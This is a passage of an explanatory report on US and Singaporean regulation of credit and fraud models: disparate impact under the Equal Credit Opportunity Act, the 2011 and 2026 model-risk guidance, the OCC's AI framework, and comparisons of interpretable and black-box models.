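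The CFPB's main argument is that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has no language about effects comparable to that in the employment, age discrimination and housing laws. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate impact claims under those laws, but only after examining the text of each. The CFPB also says the 1977 regulation relied only on reports by congressional committees. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows disparate impact claims.

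Those reports are the best evidence against the CFPB's reading of the Act. In 1976, a Senate committee wrote that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices, and cited the Supreme Court's leading employment case as a guide. Congress has also amended the Act since 1977 but has left the effects test in the regulation. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026) argues that the rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says it is unclear whether the courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

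President Trump's executive order of April 2025 told agencies to abandon disparate impact as far as possible, partly to avoid violating the Constitution. The policy concern is that a lender afraid of being sued over a gap between groups will treat people according to race to close it. Reweighing partly supports this concern, because it assigns weights by group. The search for an alternative to Upstart's model is less open to this objection, since the monitors changed inputs and settings and would have applied the same model to everyone. Lenders can also fairly complain that no regulator told them how much accuracy they had to give up.

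Supporters of disparate impact can reply that a model has no intent to prove. A college default rate looks neutral, and its effect on Black applicants appears only when someone measures the results. If the law forbids only intentional discrimination, a lender has less reason to measure them, or to adopt a model like Upstart's Model 2 even when its drawbacks are small. This is a strong practical case for testing, but it does not settle what the law Congress enacted prohibits.

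### What other laws still cover

The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims under that act in 2015. Leung lists California, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York as states whose own laws still recognise disparate impact. Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* (2025) describes the Earnest settlement as part of a wave of state action that came while federal enforcement declined.

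Massachusetts argued that Earnest's use of the college default rate breached both the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the state's ban on unfair and deceptive practices. The new Regulation B weakens the first argument, but the state can still make the second. A lender that uses one model nationwide may therefore have to keep testing it for discrimination, while a lender that operates only in states without such laws has less reason to. A borrower in those states who suspects disparate impact in a car loan or credit card decision would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Act.

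Fraud models were never fully covered, because the federal credit law generally does not apply when a bank freezes an ordinary account.

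## How US bank supervisors treat opaque models: the guidance of 2011 and 2026

Credit and discrimination laws protect the people a bank scores, while bank supervisors worry more about the bank itself, which can lose money or become unsound if it trusts a bad model. In 2011, US supervisors issued detailed guidance on how banks should check their models. For fifteen years, that guidance made opaque models slow and expensive to approve. Supervisors replaced it with a shorter, looser version in April 2026, and in November the OCC gave its examiners a separate guide to AI.

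### What the 2011 guidance asked of banks

Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks relied on complex risk models that underestimated how severe simultaneous losses could be. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, attributes part of the losses to a lack of independent challenge to those models. The Federal Reserve and OCC issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7, to prevent a repeat. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third federal bank supervisor, adopted it in 2017.

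The guidance defined a model broadly, as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories and assumptions to turn data into estimates. A credit scorecard, a fraud score and a spreadsheet that forecasts losses could all qualify. So could a method based on an expert's opinions, as long as it produced a number. A bank had to list all its models in an inventory and review each at least once a year.

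The central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with a reason to look for a model's weaknesses, the technical skill to find them and enough influence to get the model changed. The supervisors did not think a model's users could do this alone, because people are less likely to question results that favour them. For example, a manager whose bonus depends on low fraud losses has little reason to complain that a model blocks too many honest payments.

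Validators examined whether the model's design made sense, monitored the model in use, and compared its predictions with what happened. They generally had no stake in the model's approval. If they found serious faults, the bank was supposed to restrict the model tightly or not use it. The documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with the model to understand how it worked.

The guidance did not ban black-box models, but a bank that wanted to use one had to explain its design to a sceptical colleague, and a scorecard was far easier to get approved.

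### A purchased fraud model goes through validation

Suppose a bank buys a vendor's fraud model that scores each outgoing payment from 0 to 999, and the bank holds payments that score 900 or more. Under the 2011 guidance, the bank had to check the vendor's model by the same principles it applied to models it built itself.

The bank first has trouble with the inventory, which should list the model's inputs, because the vendor will say only that the model uses "device, behavioural and network data". The vendor also reports that the model catches 80% of fraud across all its clients. That average may not apply to this bank if those clients mostly serve city dwellers and the bank serves farmers, who make a few very large payments for machinery. The guidance told banks to ask what data the vendor had used and whether it resembled their own customers' data.

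Next, the validator checks whether the design makes sense. She cannot read the formula, so she tests the model from outside, as the guidance suggested for vendors' models. She raises the amount of a test payment from $1,900 to $2,100, and the score moves from 400 to 410. Then she changes the time from 22:59 to 23:01, and the score jumps to 930. The guidance treated such a large response to a small change in input as a sign of an unstable model. In an interpretable model, she could have looked up how the time of day affected the score. Here she finds only the jumps she happens to test for, and she cannot vary data that the vendor adds from its own records, such as a recipient's history at other banks.

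She can also compare the model with a simple one built by the bank. She runs both on a month of past payments that the bank let through, and sets each to flag 2,000. They agree on 1,400. Of the 600 that only the vendor's model flags, 150 were fraudulent, compared with 60 of the 600 that only the simple model flags. The vendor's model catches 90 more frauds while flagging the same number of payments. That is a good reason to buy it, but the comparison does not explain why it flagged 450 honest payments that the simple model did not.

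Once the model is in use, the bank's analysts release 1,200 of the 2,000 payments it holds each month, and nearly all of those released turn out to be legitimate. The guidance called such decisions overrides and told banks to analyse them, because a high rate of overrides often means the model needs revision. If the bank had built an interpretable model, its developers could look for the factor that kept causing false positives and reduce its weight. With the vendor's model, the bank has to ask the vendor to do this or raise the threshold for everyone, which would let more fraud through.

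If the vendor retrains the model every month, a validation from January is weak evidence about the version used in June. The bank was supposed to validate material changes and have a plan in case the vendor withdrew the product.

A determined bank could get the model through this process with incomplete documentation. The process would show fairly well whether the score worked for the bank overall, but it would not ensure that a customer whose payment the bank held could find out why.

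### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on models used in AML work. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring, according to its *Model Risk Management* (2026).

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is a model? | Any quantitative method that turns data into estimates using theories and assumptions | Only a complex one |
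| How often should the bank review it? | At least once a year | It depends on the model |
| Who validates it? | Generally people with no stake in the result | The rigour of the review matters more than the organisation chart |
| May the bank use it before validation? | Only if validation is not feasible, with other controls | Also if there is an urgent business need, with other controls |
| What if staff keep overriding it? | Analyse why | No specific advice |

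The new guidance mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) gives the earlier cut-off as $1 billion. The guidance may still be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models. The change reduces the pressure on smaller banks, which are probably the most likely to buy their models from vendors because they have fewer people who can build them.

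A bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring the 2026 guidance. To criticize a bank for an unvalidated fraud model, an examiner must now link the model to a breach of the law or an unsafe or unsound practice. Guidance never had the force of a statute, but banks treated the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, as if it did. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the law that lets Congress overturn agency rules.

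The agencies also narrowed their definition of model risk. In 2011 they defined it as the potential for "adverse consequences", and their examples included damage to a bank's reputation. They now define it as the potential for "adverse financial consequences" and no longer include reputation in the examples. Under either definition, the harm to a customer whose wages a bank freezes by mistake matters mainly if it also harms the bank, and the new wording makes this clearer.

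The guidance excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must decide for themselves how to control them. The guidance still covers other AI, including the boosted trees that many banks use to detect fraud. A bank could therefore have more guidance on the model that scores a payment than on the AI agent that freezes the account based on that score.

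The most useful change for opaque models in the 2026 guidance is a sentence on conceptual soundness, meaning whether a model's design makes sense. The agencies accept that examining a model's theory may be impractical, and that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may work better. The validator in the example could now present her comparison with the simple model as evidence of sound design. In 2011, the agencies already suggested benchmarking for vendors' products and for monitoring, but they warned banks not to be too reassured by a close match. Two models trained on the same past decisions can match because they share the same mistake.

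Interpretability measures are only as reliable as the tools that produce them, and some of the tools that Blattner and Spiess tested did no better than random choice. Even a bank whose tool describes its model well on average could satisfy its supervisor and still breach its separate duty to give each refused applicant accurate reasons.

### Are rules learned from data models?

The new definition leaves out "deterministic rule-based processes and software" with no statistical, economic or financial theories behind their design or use. A deterministic process always gives the same answer for the same input. Orrick expects that banks may be able to take simple rule systems off their model inventories.

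Suppose a bank holds any payment over $2,000 from an account less than 30 days old. A fraud manager may have written this rule from experience, or a program may have searched five million past payments and found that these cut-offs best separated fraud from honest payments. The rule would stop the same customers either way. But if the program produced it, its design is based on statistics, so the exclusion should not cover it.

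That reading assumes that the condition about theories applies to rule-based processes as well as to software. The sentence can also be read as excluding every deterministic rule-based process, and Orrick's paraphrase is closer to this reading. But this would exclude too much. Most trained models are deterministic once training ends, and a decision tree can be written as a list of if-then rules, so a bank could remove almost any tree from its inventory by rewriting it as rules.

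Falling outside the exclusion does not make something a model either. It must also be complex and produce a quantitative estimate. These tests give different answers for different kinds of rules:

| Rule system | Probably a model under the 2026 guidance? |
|---|---|
| One rule that a manager wrote from experience | No |
| One rule that a program learned from past payments | Doubtful, because it is simple and gives only a yes or no |
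| 200 learned rules that add up to a fraud score | Yes |
| A manager's rule whose $2,000 limit analysts adjust using past losses | Unclear |

The agencies have not said whether rules learned from data count as models. A cautious bank would include them in its model inventory, because a program that searches millions of payments can find patterns that exist only by chance, and a validator could catch these by testing the rules on new data. Rules written by hand also need testing, because an expert's memory can be just as misleading.

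Bank of America's 2020 filter, which applied three fixed conditions, would very likely fall outside the 2026 guidance. Even SR 11-7 may not have covered it, because it produced a verdict rather than an estimate. Excluding such tools makes sense if model risk comes from complexity, but in this case the harm came from how the bank used a simple result. The exclusion might also lead managers to choose rules partly to avoid validation, whether or not the rules perform well. Under the 2026 guidance, banks should still apply suitable controls to tools it does not cover, but they decide what those controls are.

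### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC addressed AI again on 4 November 2026 in Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence*. The title comes from a presidential executive order issued in September. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean what people usually call artificial intelligence, so the term includes an ordinary machine-learning fraud score. The framework covers credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, and it includes the AI agents that the April guidance left out.

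Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises its six pillars. Applied to an agent that freezes accounts when it suspects fraud, they would lead an examiner to ask roughly the following:

- Purpose: what may the agent do? Can it freeze a whole account, or only hold one payment?
- Risk: what happens if it is wrong, and how quickly can the bank undo it?
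- Control: what stops it from going beyond its permissions?
- Oversight: who watches it, and which executive answers for it?
- Resilience: can the bank switch it off and keep making payments?
- Assurance: what evidence shows that these controls still work?

A bank may grade each use by its potential consequences, the degree of human oversight and the "transfer of agency", meaning how much the bank lets the system do by itself. Technical sophistication matters less, so a large language model that drafts internal memos could rank as less risky than a small model that closes accounts. This is a better way to sort risks than the April definition, which starts with whether a method is complex. Bank of America's filter would have ranked near the top if it counted as AI, but its three handwritten conditions may not qualify.

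The framework describes two forms of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and has the authority and practical ability to step in. The choice depends on the consequences, whether the bank can reverse them, and the volume of cases.

Volume often determines whether a bank can review each held payment or must monitor the system as a whole. Suppose a system holds 1% of two million payments a day. At two minutes each, reviewing those 20,000 payments would take 667 hours, or about 83 analysts working eight-hour days. A few people could instead monitor the share of payments held and intervene if it doubled. They would notice a major breakdown. But if a fault wrongly held 300 more payments a day, all from people sending money to one country, the share would rise only from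 1% to 1.015%, and nobody would notice. Monitoring can catch such faults only if the bank also tracks smaller groups and listens to complaints.

Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) stresses that the framework is a resource for examiners. It creates no new expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Banks will very likely read it anyway, because it lists what an examiner may ask.

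### Better Markets' criticism and the case for flexibility

Better Markets, a non-profit group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, attacked the framework on 23 November. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports the group's main complaint, that the framework does not deal with AI models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. The framework leaves banks to work out for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, who directs the group's work on AI, asked how a bank could call its processes credible if it could not explain a refusal.

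The OCC has a partial answer. Lenders already have to give accurate reasons for refusing credit, and the framework notes that AI does not change a bank's legal obligations. It also lists explainability among the factors for grading a use of AI, and warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. But these obligations do little for borrowers unless someone checks that lenders meet them. Now that the CFPB has cut back its enforcement, bank examiners are among the few officials who might compare refusal letters with the model behind them. An instruction in the framework to make that comparison would have helped borrowers.

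Phillip Basil, also of Better Markets, said the framework skips the principle that boards and senior managers are ultimately responsible for a bank's risks. That seems overstated, because in Morrison Foerster's summary the board and senior management may set limits, name accountable executives and receive reports. But "may" is weaker than the wording of SR 11-7, which stated outright that the board was ultimately responsible.

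Basil also found the framework inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk. The framework tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category or require a separate "risk appetite" (the amount of risk a bank is willing to take) for it, yet suggests that boards may set one. These statements are compatible, but a bank could reasonably be unsure whether examiners would prefer that it set one.

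In a broader report the week before, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. Existing law already largely requires such explanations. Audits would add more, because auditors could check whether the reasons in lenders' letters are true.

One argument for flexibility is that, according to Orrick, examiners and banks applied the old guidance, SR 11-7, more rigidly than its writers intended, especially at small banks. In 2025 the OCC had to tell community banks that it did not require them to validate every model annually. The OCC (2026) presented the April changes as reducing unnecessary burden and concentrating on real risks, and the American Bankers Association welcomed the room for innovation.

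Delay also weakens fraud detection. If full validation takes three months and fraudsters change their methods every month, the bank is always defending itself against old methods. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) cites the OCC's warning that AI helps criminals commit fraud and makes attacks faster and more sophisticated. The agencies nonetheless withdrew the 2021 AML statement, which had offered banks flexibility to update their systems rapidly, and Orrick notes that nothing specific has replaced it.

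Detailed rules on new technology may also go out of date before banks have finished complying with them. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, accepts that the technology is changing too fast for definitive guidance to be practical, but says banks must still address the risks. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools for checking that AI systems operate safely.

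The American Banker article agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit for large language models, but objects to removing it for such systems without a replacement. SR 11-7 assumed one model with a named owner. When several agents work in sequence, each passing its output to the next, a mistake can spread before anyone notices. The November framework has since filled part of this gap, at least for OCC examiners.

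Neither side has measured how much harm the old guidance prevented or how many good models it kept out of use. That guidance was in force when Bank of America rejected honest claims and for most of the period when Wells Fargo froze whole accounts over single deposits, so stricter model guidance does not guarantee that customers are treated decently. But validation may have stopped other bad models before they affected customers, and those cases would not appear in court records.

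### Singapore's guidelines and the price of explainability

Singapore has set firmer expectations and a longer timetable. Its central bank and financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026), they apply to all financial institutions and all AI technologies, and firms can adapt them to their own risks. The guidelines have no cut-off like the $30 billion in the US guidance, and they cover generative AI from the start.

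According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts of MAS's guidelines that cover oversight and risk management systems apply from October 2027, and those that cover controls over a system's life cycle apply from October 2028. US supervisors responded to rapid change by leaving generative AI out of their April guidance, whereas MAS included it and gave firms time to prepare. Tan (2026), in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, reports that MAS will consult firms in 2027 on what more they need for AI agents.

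The draft of November 2025 describes the controls more fully. Rahmat Lim's *MAS consults on proposed Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2025) describes it as setting out supervisors' expectations, which the OCC says its own framework does not do. The press release on the draft, carried by Mondo Visione, lists fairness, explainability and human oversight among the areas where firms should have controls. How strong these need to be depends on the AI's impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it. A black-box fraud score that blocks payments automatically would rank high on all three.

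CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms in Singapore also remain responsible for AI systems that third parties develop, operate or provide. The US agencies likewise expect a bank to understand a vendor's model even if it never sees the code. A bank in either country remains responsible for a score even if the vendor refuses to explain it.

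Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, writing for the Financial Stability Institute, the part of the Bank for International Settlements that advises supervisors, define explainability as the extent to which a model's output can be explained to a person. According to a summary by CDBF, a Swiss centre for banking law, they argue that existing rules on model risk, if supervisors apply them strictly, in effect prohibit the most advanced models and may deprive banks of better tools. They therefore recommend that the explanation required should depend on how critical the use is and how complex the model is. An internal chatbot would need less explanation than a system that makes decisions about customers. Global Relay's *BIS Report says regulatory action on AI model explainability is imperative* describes this as a middle ground between performance and explainability.

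How much a bank gains by choosing a black-box model over an interpretable one depends on what it counts as performance. Suppose a bank faces 100 attempted frauds of $2,000 each. An interpretable model catches 70 of them and wrongly holds 500 honest payments. A black-box model catches 80, also with 500 wrongful holds. Catching the extra ten frauds saves $20,000. But analysts need 12 minutes to review each alert from the black box, compared with 5 minutes when they can see the reasons for an alert. The black box therefore adds about 68 hours of work, which costs roughly $3,400 at $50 an hour.

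The bank is still about $16,600 better off with the black box, but 500 honest customers wait longer for their payments, and the bank finds it harder to tell them why. The calculation omits these customers' losses unless they complain or leave. A supervisor who lets a bank use a less explainable model because it performs better should therefore ask the bank to include false positives and delays in its measure of performance, along with the fraud it catches.

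## Rule systems and interpretable models as an auditable alternative

A validator can read how a rule system or an interpretable model reaches a result. If she cannot read a vendor's fraud model, she has to test it from outside and may miss its faults. A readable system can still produce bad results, as Bank of America's three-condition filter showed, but other people can find out what is wrong with it. Readable systems may be less accurate. The loss is often small on credit data and can be large on fraud data, though few studies have compared black-box models with the best interpretable ones.

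### One rule and the record it leaves

Suppose a bank holds a payment for review if all three of these conditions are true:

- the customer is using a new device;
- the customer added the payee within the past 24 hours;
- the amount is more than five times the customer's usual payment.

A large payment from a new phone to a new payee looks like a thief emptying someone else's account, although each of these signs is innocent by itself, since people buy phones, hire builders and sometimes spend a lot.

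The bank must define its terms before a computer can apply the rule. Say that "new" means first seen within the past week, and the "usual payment" is the customer's median payment over the past 90 days. When the rule holds a payment, the system saves a record:

| Item | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Rule | New-payee hold, version 7 |
| Payment | €1,500 on 3 March at 14:32 |
| Device | First seen on 3 March at 14:20 |
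| Payee | Added on 3 March at 14:27 |
| Usual payment | €120, so this one is 12.5 times as large |
| Action | Held for review |
| Outcome | Analyst phoned the customer and released it at 15:10 |

If the customer complains in June, the bank can replay the decision by running version 7 on the saved values. It can't rely on June's figures, because her usual payment may have risen to €350 by then. €1,500 is only 4.3 times that, so the replay would wrongly suggest that the bank had no reason to hold the payment. A bank can also replay a black-box decision if it keeps the old model and inputs, but the replay only confirms the score. The rule's record shows which facts caused the hold and that a payment of €600 would have gone through.

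Before using the rule, the bank tests it on past payments whose outcomes it knows. Suppose last year's payments included 1,000 frauds, and the rule would have flagged 2,000 payments, 500 of them fraudulent. Its precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 500 ÷ 2,000 = 25%. Its recall, the share of all fraud that it flags, is 500 ÷ 1,000 = 50%. The other 1,500 flags are false positives. If the bank raised the multiple from five to ten, the rule might flag 800 payments, 320 of them fraudulent. Precision would rise to 40% and recall would fall to 32%. The bank would delay 1,020 fewer legitimate payments but miss 180 more frauds, a trade-off that a manager can weigh without training in statistics.

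The test is incomplete because the bank never learned the outcome of payments that older rules blocked. A careful bank therefore also runs the new rule for a few weeks without acting on its results, recording which payments it would have held. Someone other than the rule's writer should then approve it, with the test results on file, so that anyone who later questions the rule can find out who approved it and why.

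### Scorecards, additive models and rule lists

A single rule gives only a yes or no, but lenders usually want to rank applicants, so they have traditionally used points-based scorecards. Developers often derive these from logistic regression, in which each one-unit increase in an input multiplies the odds of default by a fixed factor. If the weight for a missed payment is 0.7, each extra missed payment roughly doubles the odds ($e^{0.7}\approx 2$), whatever else is in the application. Developers can then convert the weights into points.

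Fixed weights are too rigid for some inputs. Risk may fall steeply as income rises from €15,000 to €30,000 and hardly change between €80,000 and €95,000. An additive model replaces each weight with a curve:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_d(x_d)$$

Here $p$ is the probability of default, $x_1$ to $x_d$ are the inputs, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and each $f_j$ is a curve that the program learns from past cases. A validator can print every curve and work out any applicant's score by hand. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, describes scorecards as the simplest members of this family.

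Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025), in *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, describe a popular interpretable model called the explainable boosting machine. It fits small decision trees to one input at a time, cycling through the inputs thousands of times, then adds up each input's trees to form a curve. It can also learn effects for pairs of inputs. In their data from the lending platform Lending Club, the effect for one pair implied that people with small loans and high salaries were more likely to default than people with large loans and low salaries. Because they could see this odd result, they could test the model without such pairs. Including nine pairs improved the model by at most 0.4%.

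A rule list is shorter still, with a few if-then statements that the bank works down until one fits. For example, it might refuse anyone with more than three missed payments in the past year, otherwise approve anyone whose debts are below a fifth of income, and otherwise ask an employee. A program can choose the conditions from past cases. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) combines the two ideas by turning each input into a few flags, such as "income below €18,000", and giving each flag a weight. By default, a blank answer sets off no flag, so the model needs no estimate of an applicant's missing income.

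### When a model ranks and rules decide

Many banks and merchants combine a model with rules. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020), a study by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, describes the usual arrangement. A model gives each payment a score between 0 and 1, and rules combine the score with other facts to accept the payment, decline it or alert an analyst. One payment can trigger several rules with conflicting actions, so each rule has a priority. For example, if one rule declines every payment that scores above 0.9, a payment that scores 0.93 can still go through if a higher-priority rule accepts payments to a landlord whom the customer has paid for years. Some rules also add an email address or card to a blacklist, which other rules then check.

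When a bank applies rules to a model's risk score, an auditor can easily see what the bank did, but not always why. If a payment to a stranger scores 0.93, the record shows that the bank declined it because the score was above 0.9. The rules don't make it any easier to find out why the model scored the payment 0.93 rather than 0.3.

Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026), in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations*, try to measure how opaque each decision is. Their model starts with a scorecard's estimate, which boosted trees then correct. The interpretable share of a decision is the scorecard's estimate divided by the sum of that estimate and the size of the correction. If the scorecard gives 10% and the trees add 5 points, the share is 10 ÷ 15 = 67%. Any decision with a share below 70% counts as driven by the trees, the opaque part of the model.

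Kanziga and colleagues applied this to survey data from four East African countries, predicting who had a bank account as a stand-in for lending decisions. Rural people fell into the opaque category more often than urban people, by 18 percentage points. For people with at most primary education the gap was 32 points, while men and women differed little. The formula probably exaggerates these gaps. The same 5-point correction to an estimate of 60% leaves an interpretable share of 92%, so groups with low estimates fall into the opaque category more often even if the trees correct everyone equally. They acknowledge that the measure depends on the size of the estimate. Their worry is still reasonable, because refusals may be hardest to explain for the people with the thinnest records.

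### FICO's 2018 contest and Rudin's argument

FICO, the company behind the main US credit score, held a contest in 2018 using real applications for home equity credit lines. Entrants had to predict who would repay and explain their predictions. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI*, a summary of an article Rudin co-wrote, says the goal was to build a black box and then explain it, and that one team broke the rules by submitting an interpretable model.

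That team, based mainly at Duke University, included Rudin. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2018) describes its entry as a "two-layer additive risk model". The model combines related inputs into a few subscales, each meaningful on its own, and then combines the subscales into an overall risk. The paper reports that it was as accurate as other neural networks. For each applicant, the model could also produce a short statement that was guaranteed to hold for everyone in the data, unlike a post hoc explanation. One such statement might be that the model rated every past applicant with a history under two years and at least three late payments as high-risk. The team received a special recognition award from FICO, according to its later paper, *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021).

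Like the Duke team, the IBM researchers who won first place submitted an interpretable model. It consisted of two rules with three conditions each. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) reports that it was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. That difference amounts to about 200 more misjudged people among 10,000 applicants. FICO's evaluators showed data scientists the explanations without the predictions and asked them to work out what the model would predict, which is easy with only six conditions to apply. This tested whether an expert could follow the model, which matters to an analyst or validator, but not whether a refused applicant would learn anything useful.

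Rudin argues from such cases that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth. If the data are structured and the inputs are meaningful, as they usually are in lending, complex models are often not significantly more accurate than simple ones once the data have been carefully prepared. In slides on the Philadelphia Fed's website, Rudin adds that explaining a black box gives it authority it does not need, and that people who use one assume somebody entered the data correctly. If a clerk types an income of €3,000 instead of €30,000, an employee who can recalculate the score has a good chance of noticing the error.

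Lenders may have other reasons to prefer black-box models. The Duke team's later paper points out that even where customers have a legal right to an explanation, credit-rating companies have little incentive to offer more than a modest one.

### How much accuracy do interpretable models lose?

One contest on one set of loans cannot settle the matter. Four studies give comparable figures for ranking accuracy (AUC) on other data:

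| Data | Logistic regression | Additive model | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.665 | 0.674 | 0.669 |
| German loan applications | 0.758 | 0.792 | 0.815 |
| Taiwanese credit cards | 0.719 | not reported | 0.775 |
| Card payments (fraud) | 0.833 | not reported | 0.934 |

The Lending Club figures come from Schwartz and colleagues, the German ones from Zhao and Welsch, and the Taiwanese ones from Kanziga and colleagues. The Lending Club test is the most realistic because the researchers trained their models on loans made up to July 2015 and tested them on later ones. The additive model did slightly better than the boosted trees, and ten of the 87 inputs gave nearly the same accuracy as all of them. However, the researchers had not tuned the boosted trees extensively, and no model predicted default very well. The German set has only 1,000 applications.

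For credit, Rudin's claim holds up fairly well if the bank uses a good additive model. Plain logistic regression loses more predictive performance, as the Taiwanese figures suggest. Lenders with very rich data may also lose more, since the gap in FinRegLab's study was about five points.

Simple models do less well in fraud detection. *Validation-Stage Combinatorial Fusion Analysis for Imbalanced Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (Han and Wu, 2026) used 590,540 card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. With each model at its chosen threshold, the boosted trees caught about 2,330 of the 4,132 frauds in the test data and raised about 1,180 false alerts. Logistic regression caught about 1,500 and raised about 2,240 false alerts. A bank that chose logistic regression would therefore miss more fraud and inconvenience more honest customers.

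Han and Wu split the payments at random, so their models could learn from payments made after the ones in the test. *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) uses data from the same source but splits it in time order. Its logistic regression had an average precision of 0.17 across different levels of recall, against 0.47 for boosted trees. With Han and Wu's random split, the figures were 0.35 and 0.64. The studies prepared the data differently, so timing may not explain the whole drop, but logistic regression scored far below boosted trees in both.

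Fraud often shows up as a combination of signals, which probably explains much of the gap between logistic regression and boosted trees. A new device or a new payee is weak evidence of fraud on its own, but the two together are much stronger evidence. Logistic regression gives each signal its own weight and cannot account for the combination unless a developer adds an interaction term. A fairer comparison with boosted trees would use an additive model that includes pairs of inputs, or a set of learned rules.

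*Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine* (Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli, 2026) tested an additive model with pairwise interactions on a well-known set of European card payments. The model caught 75.5% of the fraud, against 73.6% for boosted trees, with slightly higher precision. Those percentages would fit a test set with 110 frauds, of which the models caught 83 and 81. An interpretable model also needs interpretable inputs, and the publishers of the data had disguised 28 of the 30 by mixing the original ones together. An analyst would learn that "V17" raised the score but could do nothing with that information.

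The most useful comparison for a bank considering rules is in Martins, Bravo and colleagues (2024), in *RIFF*, another study largely by Feedzai staff. They used 3.5 million real transactions from an unnamed source and allowed each system to flag 1% of honest ones:

| System | Frauds caught per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 13 rules tuned by data scientists | 158 |
| Three or four rules learned from data | 382 |
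| Boosted trees | 531 |

A few learned rules caught more than twice as much fraud as the experts' rules at the same false-positive rate. The black-box model caught another 149 frauds per 1,000, and a bank would need a strong reason to give those up. But black-box models do not always catch more, even at a low false-positive rate. On Taiwanese credit card data, rules learned from a decision tree caught 13.9% of defaulters, against 8.4% for the boosted trees.

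*Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) compares boosted trees with ordinary limits on transaction amounts and counts. The limits caught 525 of 1,697 laundering transactions but raised 151,939 false alerts, or about 290 for each laundering transaction caught. The trees caught only 64 and raised eight false alerts. Much of that contrast comes from the trees' threshold, which was set to flag only near-certain cases. A lower threshold would have caught more laundering and raised more false alerts. A fair test would compare both systems at the same number of alerts.

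### Learning rules from past cases

The method in *RIFF* first turns each path through a decision tree into a candidate rule, such as "new device, foreign payee and more than €800". It then picks the candidate with the highest precision, removes the transactions that rule covers, and repeats this with the remaining transactions until the rules reach the limit on false positives. Experts can then read and adjust the rules.

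Some rules found this way will have looked good only by chance. In *Selection-Aware Certification of Client-Constrained Fraud Rule Portfolios Under Synthetic Distribution Shift*, Pande and Zeng (2026) account for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more candidates. They shortlist ten rules and consider all 385 combinations of up to four. Suppose a bank wants at least 60% precision and the best combination scores 65% in the test. If the bank had tested only that combination, about 280 flagged payments would be enough for 95% confidence that its true precision is at least 60%. Because the bank picked the best of 385, it needs roughly 1,300 flagged payments.

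In simulations with stable fraud patterns and 1,500 test records, choosing the combination that looked best missed the target about 21% of the time. No combination chosen by the stricter method missed its target, but that method found an acceptable combination in only 61% of cases, rising to 90% with 15,000 records. More data can reduce the effect of chance but can't protect a bank against new fraud methods, and some approved combinations failed when the simulated fraud changed after the test.

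Pande and Zeng, who work for the identity-checking company Socure, also tried their method on Feedzai's artificial account applications, where the rules it chose from its candidates caught less than 1% of the fraud. Martins and colleagues caught about 18% with rules learned from the same data, with a lower false positive rate. The two studies trained and tested their rules differently, but the gap suggests that results depend heavily on how a program generates candidate rules.

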